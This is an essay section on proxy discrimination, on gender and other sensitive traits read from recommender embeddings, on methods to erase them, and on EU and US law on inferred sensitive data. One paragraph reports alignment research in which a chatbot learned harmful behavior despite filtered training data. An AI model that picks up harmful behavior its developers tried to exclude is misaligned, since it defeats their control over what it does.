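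### Proxies with and without a good reason

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, offer a test that separates having a proxy from using it. They search a program for any step whose result is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the decision. They measure association on a scale from 0 to 1, as

1 − [H(S | A) + H(A | S)] / H(S, A)

where S is the result of the step, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high only if the step reveals the attribute and the attribute also reveals the result of the step. Without the second condition, almost any model with many inputs would fail, since all the inputs together predict nearly everything. To measure influence, the team calculates how often the decision would change if the step returned the result for a different, randomly chosen person.

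The test can catch discrimination that an audit of outcomes misses. In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) imagine a bank that approves loans for people in mostly white zip codes. To hide this, it also approves people elsewhere who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. Approvals no longer correlate with race, but the bank's program still contains a step that checks for a mostly white zip code.

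The team also trained a model to predict income without marital status and found that relationship status was acting as a proxy for marital status. After the team deleted relationship status and retrained the model, a combination of age, sex and capital losses became a new proxy.

A person then has to judge whether each use of a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues give several examples:

| Prediction or ad | Proxy | Attribute | Their view |
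|---|---|---|---|
| Which students' grades will suffer | Little time spent studying | Alcohol use | Acceptable, because study time matters for grades |
| Credit card ads | Income | Health | Justifiable |
| Credit card ads | Number of children | Health | Possibly inappropriate |
| Contraceptive ads | Low education | Religion | Potentially concerning |

Prince and Schwarcz's check can inform this judgment. Among students who drink the same amount, those who study less presumably still get worse grades, so study time predicts grades for a reason other than drinking. But the check can't show whether such a reason is good enough. For example, income matters for credit, but a lender that uses it may exclude many people whose illness has made them poor.

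The test requires access to the program and data on the attribute, so an outside researcher could not run it on Facebook. The published version also misses weak proxies that have influence only when many of them are combined, and a platform's log is likely to encode an attribute in this way. The team tested it on decision trees and other fairly simple models, and says that deep learning will probably need new techniques. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson have since adapted the idea to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*.

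Some recent work tries to improve unawareness, the practice of leaving the attribute out, instead of replacing it. The method in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* finds inputs that strongly predict a protected attribute and adjusts them to carry less information about it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policymakers may come to expect companies to find and remove strong proxies. However, removing every input that correlates with the attribute would be a mistake, because it would also remove useful inputs such as study time.

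*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes how to audit a single decision. An auditor finds a minimal set of facts that explains why, for example, a man got a good credit score. The auditor then translates those facts into ones that would show the same ability in a woman, and checks whether she would get the same result.

### What each side should concede

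A company without data on the attribute, like Breeze, can't tell whether leaving it out works. An insurer that has never recorded gender can see that its model gives night driving a weight of 5, but it can't learn that 3 of the 5 reflects being a man rather than driving at night. The privacy argument for leaving the attribute out is also weaker for a company with large behavioral logs, which could infer much of what it doesn't ask.

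Critics of leaving the attribute out should concede that the existence of a proxy does not prove harm or misuse, and that including the attribute can make matters worse when the training data record past prejudice. They should also accept that it is reasonable to distrust advertisers and lenders with people's data. Dwork and colleagues share this distrust and would have a trusted party hold the data and make the classifications instead. That party would have to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. For instance, if two people's creditworthiness differs by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of seeing a particular card offer may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization choose the scale.

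Estimating the attribute, as Meta does with race, is not a full substitute for knowing it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal treatment of estimated groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the real ones. Suppose four equally large neighborhoods are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% Black, with all other residents white, and a platform labels all residents by their neighborhood's majority. If it shows an ad only in the 60% and 10% neighborhoods, it reaches half of each estimated group, but 35% of the actual Black residents and 65% of the actual white residents. The platform could detect this gap by using the percentages instead of the labels, if the percentages are accurate.

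In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the remaining conflict as a paradox: a company must ignore the attribute to avoid treating people differently, but must consider it to avoid unequal results. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the algorithm is trained on them. Pope and Sydnor's method eases the conflict differently, because the insurer needs gender only to fit the model and can set each customer's price without it. A sample of customers who disclose their gender could be enough to fit the model if they are typical of the rest, and a separate institution could hold the data.

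## Whether the attribute is represented inside the model

When an insurer removes gender from a formula that uses only gender and night driving, the effect is visible in the weight on night driving. A recommender may store hundreds of unlabeled numbers for each user, which makes it much harder to tell whether some combination of them represents gender, pregnancy or debt.

### Three tests

Two systems can show the same ads even if one stores a number for "pregnant" and the other just adds up purchases of lotion, vitamins and cotton balls. To show that a system stores such a number, researchers need three results:

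1. A probe can read the attribute from the internal numbers of users who were not in the probe's training data.
2. Altering the internal numbers changes the output as predicted. Moving a user toward "pregnant" should bring more stroller ads and leave ads for car tires alone.
3. Both results survive controls. A probe trained on random labels should fail, a probe that gets only the raw purchases should do worse, and altering a random direction by the same amount should have less effect.

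If the probe fails, the attribute may be absent, or the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, misses an attribute that depends on the product of two numbers. The researchers may also have had too few labeled users.

If altering the numbers changes nothing, the system may store the attribute without using it. Suppose a recommender keeps two numbers per user, x for visits to pregnancy websites and y for gift purchases. It predicts clicks on baby ads from x + y, because pregnant women and future grandmothers both click. A pregnant woman at (2, 0) and a grandmother at (0, 2) both score 2. A probe can tell them apart perfectly by x − y, which is 2 for one and −2 for the other. But if a researcher moves the pregnant woman to (0, 2), her score for baby ads stays the same. (In a real system, the alteration could also fail because the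 model relies on a second copy of the information elsewhere.)

If the controls fail, the result may come from the probe rather than the model. A probe can also find patterns that are pure chance, as with the 256 numbers in the reconstruction of X's embedding, so only its accuracy on new users is useful evidence. Even that accuracy can mislead when the raw data predict the attribute just as well, as Garg's word counts did for the chatbot conversations.

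### Reading gender and age from a recommender

Researchers have often tried to read attributes from recommenders, mostly to study privacy. In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) found that a recommender can infer users' gender from their ratings alone if a fairly small number of other users disclose theirs. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), who reproduced the work, report 80.2% accuracy with a simple regression. This may be only modestly better than guessing, because if 70% of users are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time. Ratings are also the recommender's input, so the result shows that gender can be predicted from that input, not that any model represents it.

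Some of the information about a user's gender comes from their taste in genres. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked 630 people which genres they associate with men and women. Adding these stereotypes to users' movie ratings improved guesses of the users' gender.

Later studies use the embeddings. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three types of recommender without demographic data, then trained a small neural network to predict gender and age group from the user embeddings. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each group. Guessing therefore scores 50% for two groups and 33% for three, regardless of group size.

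| Data set | Gender (guessing: 50%) | Age group (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (film ratings) | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | 71–73% | 54–58% |
| LFM-2B (music) | 62–68% | 33–34% |

In the LFM-2B data, the network could not recover age at all. The reason is unclear, since the Last.fm-360K result suggests that music listening reveals something about age. Still, a recommender does not automatically represent every attribute in a recoverable form.

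Probing for an attribute seems to be more accurate with more data. In *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), balanced accuracy for gender was 63–66% on a MovieLens data set with about 1,000 users and 71–76% on one with about 6,000. The larger set gives both the recommender and the probe more to learn from.

An outsider can also infer gender from the recommendations. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) guessed it correctly for 71% of users from ten recommended films, compared with 51–52% from ten random ones. Replacing half of the recommendations with random films lowered accuracy to 68% on one data set and 60% on the other, while the mixed lists kept 68% and 77% of their value, respectively, by the recommender's own scores. So men and women were getting different films, but this could happen whether or not the model represents gender internally.

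### Looking for variables without labels

A probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions and represents each embedding as a combination of a few of them. A language model then names a direction by examining the users who score high on it.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, explain why such directions should exist. They assume that each shopper's behavior mixes a few patterns, such as "dog lover" and "new parent". If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the products they bought, then

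u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ

where wₖ is the share of the user's purchases that come from pattern k, and dₖ is the average embedding of the products in that pattern. Someone whose purchases are 70% for a dog and 30% for a baby will be near 0.7 × d(dog) + 0.3 × d(baby). The embedding then has a direction for new parents although nobody put it there. For neural networks, the equation holds only approximately.

The team tested this on 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers who had also answered a survey about life events. A language model picked the directions whose names fitted a description such as "new parent", and the team ranked users by those directions. For two events, becoming a parent and moving house, the top of the ranking contained on average 5.3 times as many people who had experienced the event as a random sample. Since 21.5% of all users had moved, the ratio for moving can't exceed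 4.7 even if everyone in the top group had moved, so the ratio for new parents must be at least 5.9. New parents were 5.2% of all users, so they made up at least 30% of the top group.

The team left out divorce, job changes and some other events because too few people reported them or because they didn't change what people bought, so the method works for traits that affect shopping. The embeddings also summarized purchases by category, so the direction may represent buying baby products rather than having a baby.

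Kozaczuk's team also did not compare the trained autoencoder with a random one on the real purchases. Earlier research had found that autoencoders with random, frozen directions can do as well as trained ones inside language models. In the team's simulated data, a similar random version kept up with the trained one only when the embeddings were very short.

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter trained a recommender on ratings of Amazon fashion products and found that six of 50 autoencoder units responded to women's clothing. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations for 50 users. Increasing the six units' values by half raised this share to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%.

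The change is in the predicted direction but amounts to about half an item in a list of 50, and the paper reports no comparison with six random units. Turning the units down mainly removed items such as bras, lingerie and flats. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the units encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing, not a general label for gender. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) steer recommenders in a similar way, but they alter properties of the items instead of traits of the users.

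### Removing the attribute

A company that doesn't want its embeddings to reveal gender can try to remove that information. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) trains a recommender against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the embedding. The recommender is trained both to make good recommendations and to make the adversary fail. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends this to gender and age together. Other methods add random noise or adjust the finished embeddings until they look alike across groups.

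Feng's and Yu's teams compared these approaches. They measured recommendation quality by how high the recommender ranked an item the user had chosen.

| Method | Fall in the probe's accuracy (Feng; Yu) | Fall in recommendation quality (Feng; Yu) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19%; 13% | 59%; 48% |
| Adjusting the finished embeddings | 22%; 21% | 9%; 6% |
| Adversarial training | 13%; 18% | 15%; 30% |
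| The team's own method | 29%; 24% | 6%; 3% |

Guessing is sometimes right, so the probe's accuracy can't fall to zero. In Feng's study, a fall of about 30% would mean that nothing readable was left. Each team found that its own method worked best, and the two papers share several authors, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

A model can still represent an attribute even when the adversary trained to detect it scores poorly. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy ended up at about 50%, no better than guessing, but a new probe trained on the same representations did substantially better.

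In one of Feng's tests, adversarial training even made gender easier to detect, raising the probe's balanced accuracy from 72% to 98%. Feng and colleagues describe such training as unstable. The recommender may have learned to make the adversary consistently wrong, for example by moving men to where the adversary predicted women. A new probe could then recover gender by swapping the labels. Feng's own method hid gender better. On MovieLens 1M, none of eight other types of probe exceeded 54% for gender.

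*Linear erasure* calculates which direction to remove instead of training an adversary. The best-known method, LEACE, guarantees that no linear probe can predict the attribute better than by always giving the same answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the direction, and that nonlinear probes may still recover the attribute.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that an attribute can also remain readable within subgroups. Suppose an internal number is +1 for women who bought something and men who didn't, and −1 for men who bought something and women who didn't. If half of each gender bought something, the number averages zero for both, and a linear probe can't detect gender from it. But anyone who knows who made a purchase, as the platform does, can read gender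 perfectly from the number.

Removing nonlinear traces is harder. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), training against nonlinear adversaries often leaves part of the attribute behind. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) proposes a gradual method and tracks how much useful information it destroys along the way. The method destroyed less useful information in more capable models, whose internal representations keep different attributes better separated.

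### Race in chest X-rays

Research on chest X-rays shows why being able to read an attribute from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks scored an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 (guessing scores 0.5).

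The team could not find the cue. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together scored at most 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases, one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole image.

These networks were trained on race labels. To test whether a network trained only to detect disease also learns race, Gichoya's team froze such a network and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. This method, called a probe, could predict race even where race and disease were poorly correlated. The team concluded that diagnostic models risk using race.

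Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that the probe can't establish this. The network's last layer determines which internal numbers affect the diagnosis, and the probe replaces that layer. Disease and race may depend on the same numbers in different combinations, just as x + y predicted clicks on baby ads and x − y revealed pregnancy. Such a model could be safe to use even though a probe can read race from it. But if race and disease can't be separated in the internal numbers, a model that detects one will respond to the other to some degree.

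Glocker's team used the same two collections as Gichoya's team, with about 310,000 scans in total. Earlier studies had found that models trained on these scans make different errors for different racial groups. But the groups also differ in age and health. In one collection, 38% of Black patients' scans showed no disease, compared with 29% of white patients' scans, and such differences can shift error rates even if a model ignores race. When the team resampled the test data to make the groups comparable, part of the disparity disappeared. The rest could come from the models' use of race or from something else.

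The direct test would be to alter the internal numbers that encode race and see whether the diagnosis changes. Karvonen and Marks did this with the models that screened résumés, and the decisions changed, so those models were using the information about race that could be read from their internal numbers.

Other medical images give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. Predictions of race were much less accurate, transferred poorly between hospitals, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

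### Why training might create such a variable

Many researchers expect models to represent attributes that nobody asked for. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, mention an existing name for this, "overlearning". The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a recommender for predicting behavior.
2. Hidden traits, such as pregnancy, affect many behaviors at once.
3. A model with limited space predicts better if it stores one number for the trait than if it stores every effect separately.
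4. Training tends to find such savings.

The first premise is true of almost every system discussed so far, but whether the second is true depends on the trait. Pregnancy changes what people buy, but the Amazon team could not use some of the life events in its survey because purchases did not reflect them.

The third depends on how many predictions the trait affects. Suppose a shop uses 50 signals to predict sales of 1,000 baby products. With a separate weight for every combination of signal and product, it needs 50,000 weights. If it first combines the signals into a single number for pregnancy, it needs 50 weights to calculate the number and 1,000 to apply it, or 1,050 in total. It also needs less data to learn fewer weights. But if the shop sells only one baby product, it needs just 50 weights without the extra number, so adding it saves nothing. The invented platform had no reason to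 store a number for criminal charges because they affected predictions for only the defense lawyer's ad, but a large retailer has good reason to store one for new parents.

The fourth premise is true by design for matrix factorization, which computes the few numbers that best reproduce the data. For neural networks, the premise has to be tested. Kozaczuk's team had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers, based on 75 patterns, and trained a transformer on them. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns from the transformer's embeddings. This supports the premise, though the team had built the patterns into the data, and real shoppers may not fit such distinct patterns.

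Skeptics reply that a system can act on a sensitive attribute by combining many weak cues, without any single variable that represents the attribute. This is a good description of a system with one or a few ads, but it is less plausible for one that predicts thousands of related purchases.

Another objection is that probes find what researchers train them to find. A probe trained on gender labels will find a gender direction whether or not the model uses it. Comparing the result with a probe trained on random labels can rule out chance, but it doesn't resolve this objection, because the data does contain information about gender. Altering the model's internal values is a better response, because it tests whether the model uses the direction. Autoencoders partly address the objection because researchers don't choose the attribute in advance, though they still have to name what the autoencoder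 finds.

A variable can also pass all three tests and still be mislabeled. A number that summarizes baby-related shopping may be high for pregnant women, grandmothers and women who have miscarried. To find out what it represents, researchers would have to look at people who shop for baby products but aren't pregnant, or who are pregnant but don't shop for them. If the number stays high after a pregnancy loss, it tracks past behavior rather than pregnancy. The baby ads that bereaved women kept seeing are consistent with this, although nobody has examined the numbers behind them.

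The argument is therefore most convincing for broad patterns of behavior that overlap with sensitive attributes. The overlap is closer when the attribute strongly influences what people do on the platform, as political leaning apparently does for the accounts in the French study of X. The recommender studies in this section examined mainly gender, age, parenthood and moving house, on public data sets. They did not test for debt or illness, or look inside a recommender in use at a company.

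### Controlling a model by withholding data

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, face a similar problem when they try to control a model by leaving something out of its training. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned harmful behavior even after they had filtered out most of the clearly harmful conversations.

The recommender studies likewise suggest that withholding an attribute doesn't keep it out of the model if there are traces of it throughout the data. Yu and colleagues note that even retraining a recommender from scratch can't remove gender, because gender was never in the training data and so can't be deleted from it. *FedAU2* (2025) says that recommenders still encode attributes in their embeddings even when the training data stays on users' own devices.

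Withholding data may still work in some cases. The probe could not predict age from the LFM-2B embeddings, although nobody had tried to remove that information. Gender is easy to recover because it affects taste in thousands of films. The steps for making a particular toxin probably leave far fewer traces in ordinary text, so filtering them out could work better. Developers can partly check this before training by testing how well a simple model predicts the withheld information from the remaining data. A more powerful model can probably predict whatever the simple one can, and may succeed where the simple one fails by finding a pattern it missed.

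## How the law treats inferred attributes

A recommender may hold information about a user's pregnancy or politics only as a pattern across many numbers. European privacy law protects data that "reveal" certain traits, so it may cover such a pattern even if the company never asked about the trait or tried to infer it. American law depends more on what the company intended, or on whether its decisions put a group at a disadvantage.

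### Article 9 and indirect data

Article 9 of the GDPR in principle bans processing *special category data*. These are personal data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data on health, sex life or sexual orientation; and some genetic and biometric data. The most useful exception for a platform is the user's explicit consent. Gender, age and debt are not on the list, so Article 9 does not govern whether Facebook shows lumber jobs mainly to men. A separate article covers criminal convictions and offenses.

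The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted Article 9 broadly in three rulings:

| Ruling | Data | What the data could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| C-184/20 (2022) | A partner's name in a declaration of interests published online | Sexual orientation |
| C-252/21 (2023) | Visits to websites and apps, which Meta linked to Facebook accounts | Any special category, depending on the site |
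| C-21/23 (2024) | Orders for nonprescription medicines from a pharmacy selling through Amazon | Health |

The first case concerned a Lithuanian law requiring people who receive public funds to declare their interests, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The law firm Wiggin says a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though nobody had recorded it. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a trait indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". The Austrian privacy group noyb quotes this passage in its *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025).

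In the Meta case, the court held that the ban applies even if the company isn't trying to obtain sensitive information and even if the information is wrong. If a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set. In the pharmacy case, the court treated customers' orders as health data because the medicine was probably for them, even though they might have been buying it for someone else.

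Article 9 can therefore apply even when nobody collected the attribute or meant to infer it, at least if a single item reveals it. None of the three rulings concerned a trait that emerges only from many weak signals, like the purchases behind Target's pregnancy score, but the word "cross-referencing" suggests that combinations count too. In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis similarly concludes that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough and that companies must also check for proxies and inferences. Under this reading, companies can't rely on fairness through unawareness as a defense.

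An embedding is a harder case. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say their finding about X's friend recommender makes active and passive profiling harder to tell apart. They needed an outside data set of users' political positions to find the direction in the embedding that corresponds to politics. X could argue that a company without such data can't learn anyone's politics from the embedding's 256 numbers. But X could produce the data itself, since it knows which politicians its users follow.

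Regulators and national courts have so far dealt with simpler inferences. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, argued in Norway that using it reveals nothing about sexual orientation because straight people can download it too. An appeals court rejected this argument in October 2025. The Austrian postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for party mailings. noyb reports that the final penalty was €16 million. In these cases, either the service made the trait obvious or the company set out to estimate it.

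### The ban on ads that use special category data

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, the ban has no exception for consent.

Under the GDPR, profiling includes any automated prediction of a person's interests or behavior, so predicting whether someone will click on an ad probably qualifies. Article 9 applies if special category data go into the prediction, even if the platform never predicts the sensitive trait itself. What counts as special category data depends on how broadly Article 9 is read. If a history of visits to pregnancy websites counts as health data, a platform is not allowed to use it to choose baby ads, even if the advertiser targeted everyone.

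The ban has already affected what advertisers can ask for. Civil society organizations complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which can reveal religion or politics, and LinkedIn removed the option in Europe in 2024. Outsiders have a much harder time showing that ad delivery uses sensitive data. The ban covers only ads, so it doesn't apply to X's friend suggestions or TikTok's feed.

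### A broad reading and a narrow one

The broadest reading of these rules could forbid most recommenders. Kosinski's team found that even one random Facebook Like predicts personal traits better than chance. If that is enough to "reveal" a trait, almost every log of behavior contains special category data, and the rule on mixed data extends the ban to the whole log. A platform would then need explicit consent to recommend films and could not use the log to personalize ads at all.

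In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing that most of Article 9 cover only data that "directly reveals" a trait of a specific person. The limit appeared in a leaked draft of its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the accompanying explanation, there was no significant risk if someone could infer the trait only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, or if it was uncertain whom the information concerned. noyb points out that this took the Court of Justice's wording from 2022 and reversed it.

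Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data would have covered only explicit statements such as "I am Muslim", and no longer visits to a health clinic or a political website. Data about those visits would still have been subject to the GDPR's other rules, including the need for a legal basis, but platforms can often use their own "legitimate interest" as that basis instead of consent.

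noyb's main objection is that people who publish a diagnosis would be protected while people who hide one would not. It also describes a woman who lost a child during pregnancy and then saw ads for children's products that followed the age the child would have been. She had never put her pregnancy online. noyb adds that a system may act on correlations without keeping any list of pregnant people. EDRi's *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by a network of digital rights groups, likewise argues that modern discrimination happens through inference.

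These objections are convincing, because the draft would have given companies a reason not to label what their systems had learned. But noyb acknowledges that companies find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest, which is the problem that prompted the draft.

The invented ad platform shows the weakness of requiring a minimum probability. Suppose the three browsing signals indicate an illness instead of a criminal charge, and Article 9 applies only to users who are more likely than not to be ill. It would then cover the 41.5 users with all three signals, 77% of whom are ill, but not the 400.5 users with two signals. Only 36% of that second group are ill, but they make up 144 of the 176 ill people the ad reaches. Lowering the threshold to 5% would cover all of the almost 3,000 users with at least one signal, about 87% of whom are healthy.

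### The exception for AI

The Commission dropped the "directly reveals" limit before publishing the package on November 19, 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the limit the most controversial proposal in the leaked version.

The published package instead included a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out how it would work:

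1. The company takes measures to avoid processing special category data.
2. If it finds such data in its training data or its model anyway, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the company must prevent the data from affecting outputs or reaching third parties.

The exception would not apply if a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. A later paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes the exception as covering only companies that do not aim to process such data.

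Recommender systems could count as AI under the proposal, which adopts the definition in the EU's AI Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

It is less clear what the conditions would require of a recommender. X apparently never aimed to process political opinions, which fits the exception. But if the political direction in its embedding counts as special category data, X would have to remove it or stop it from affecting recommendations. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried this on their reconstruction, the reconstruction matched X's actual recommendations less closely. X might reply that it needs the political information to make good recommendations, but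 it would then fall outside the exception.

EDRi (2026) says the exception would weaken protection of both explicit and inferred sensitive data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary critical of strict data protection, recommends adopting it.

The package is not yet law. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The position would let companies use sensitive data to train AI, subject to safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through (Ströbele Romero, 2026,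 *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Until the law changes, the court's broad reading of Article 9 stands.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

Article 9 can leave a company without the data to check its system for discrimination, as the dating app Breeze found. The EU has already changed the law on this point through a separate package on AI that took effect on July 27, 2026.

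Previously, the AI Act let only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, process special category data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, according to DPA (2026), a newsletter on digital policy. The Commission had wanted to allow such processing when "necessary" (Morrison Foerster, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*), but the final law kept the stricter standard of "strictly necessary" (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). One safeguard for high-risk systems allows this processing only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, could not achieve the same goal, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

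The change may help Breeze, because the new exception can probably cover dating apps and the earlier one did not. But users who volunteer their ethnicity may still be atypical. Article 4a doesn't cover gender or age, but companies never needed an exception from Article 9 to use those.

### Intent and effect in American law

American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. In *disparate treatment*, a company treats someone worse because of a protected trait. In *disparate impact*, a neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

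A disparate treatment claim generally requires proof of intent. A landlord who picks zip codes to keep out Black tenants is liable even if race appears nowhere in the records. If an optimizer selects the same zip codes while maximizing clicks, and nobody knew about it or wanted it, a plaintiff will struggle to prove intent. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs is a fairly good defense against such a claim.

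It is a poor defense against disparate impact, which requires no intent. The Supreme Court recognized such claims for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the employment statute in 1991. The court recognized them for housing in 2015. A case typically has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice causes the disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
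3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

For Facebook's job and housing ads, the experiments by Ali's team would help a plaintiff with the first step. At the second, Meta could argue that it shows people relevant ads. At the third, the plaintiff could point to an alternative to Meta's correction, which Imana's team tested. The Dutch institute based its decision about Facebook's job ads on indirect discrimination, the European counterpart.

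Disparate impact law covers only certain fields, chiefly jobs and housing. It provides no remedy for a woman who sees baby ads after a miscarriage or a Netflix member who sees a misleading poster.

### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the attorney general to begin repealing some of them. In the order, he argued that liability under these rules pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Meta's 2022 housing settlement did require the company to estimate users' race.

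Several agencies followed. In September 2025, the federal employment commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In November, the consumer finance bureau proposed excluding disparate impact from credit law. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations it funds. In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rules.

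An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so private plaintiffs and states can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black applicant over 40 says Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs. His résumé lists Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used as a signal of race. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, under a disparate-impact theory.

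But private plaintiffs can't easily see what an ad system does, and someone who never saw a job ad has no rejection to challenge. Government agencies can demand internal records before they sue, so their withdrawal matters more for ad delivery than for hiring.

### State privacy laws

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but some states regulate inferences:

| State law | When it covers an inference |
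|---|---|
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | The company processes other information to link a person to health data |
| Colorado's privacy rules | The company uses the inference to indicate a trait such as race, religion or a health condition |
| Connecticut's privacy law | The company uses the data to identify a health condition |
| California's Consumer Privacy Act | The company draws the inference to build a profile of the person |

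Washington's law explicitly covers "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" produced by algorithms. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy prediction score, as Target did. The score is health data even though the toiletry purchases it is based on normally are not.

All four laws refer to something the company does with the data, such as identifying a condition or building a profile. This covers Target's score well, but it is unclear whether it covers a system that predicts clicks on stroller ads without calculating a pregnancy score. One provision of California's law depends on the company's purpose, because people can't limit the use of their sensitive data if the company processes them "without the purpose of inferring characteristics". The Court of Justice, by contrast, held in the Meta case that the company's aim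 is irrelevant.

Two American cases from 2025 involved inferred attributes. In January the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against the data broker Gravy Analytics, which it had accused of selling traits inferred from people's locations, such as religious and political views. In July the health website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million. The state said Healthline had shared with advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had already received a particular diagnosis, and it did not have to show that any reader was ill.

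### What people find sensitive

European and US state laws rely on lists of sensitive traits. *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* (Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 1,000 American adults on how comfortable they were with ads on 28 topics, including eating disorder treatment, gambling websites and bicycles. Their answers formed a spectrum, with no clear line between sensitive and ordinary topics. Gambling, for instance, is not on the GDPR's list, but a system may show someone a gambling ad because it has inferred an addiction or debt.

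Survey participants were on average more comfortable with contextual ads, which are based on the page a person is viewing, than with ads based on a profile of that person. For some especially sensitive topics, they were no more comfortable with contextual ads, so a rule against profiling would leave some of the discomfort in place. The survey measured what people said about ads in general, which may differ from how they react to an ad on their own screen.

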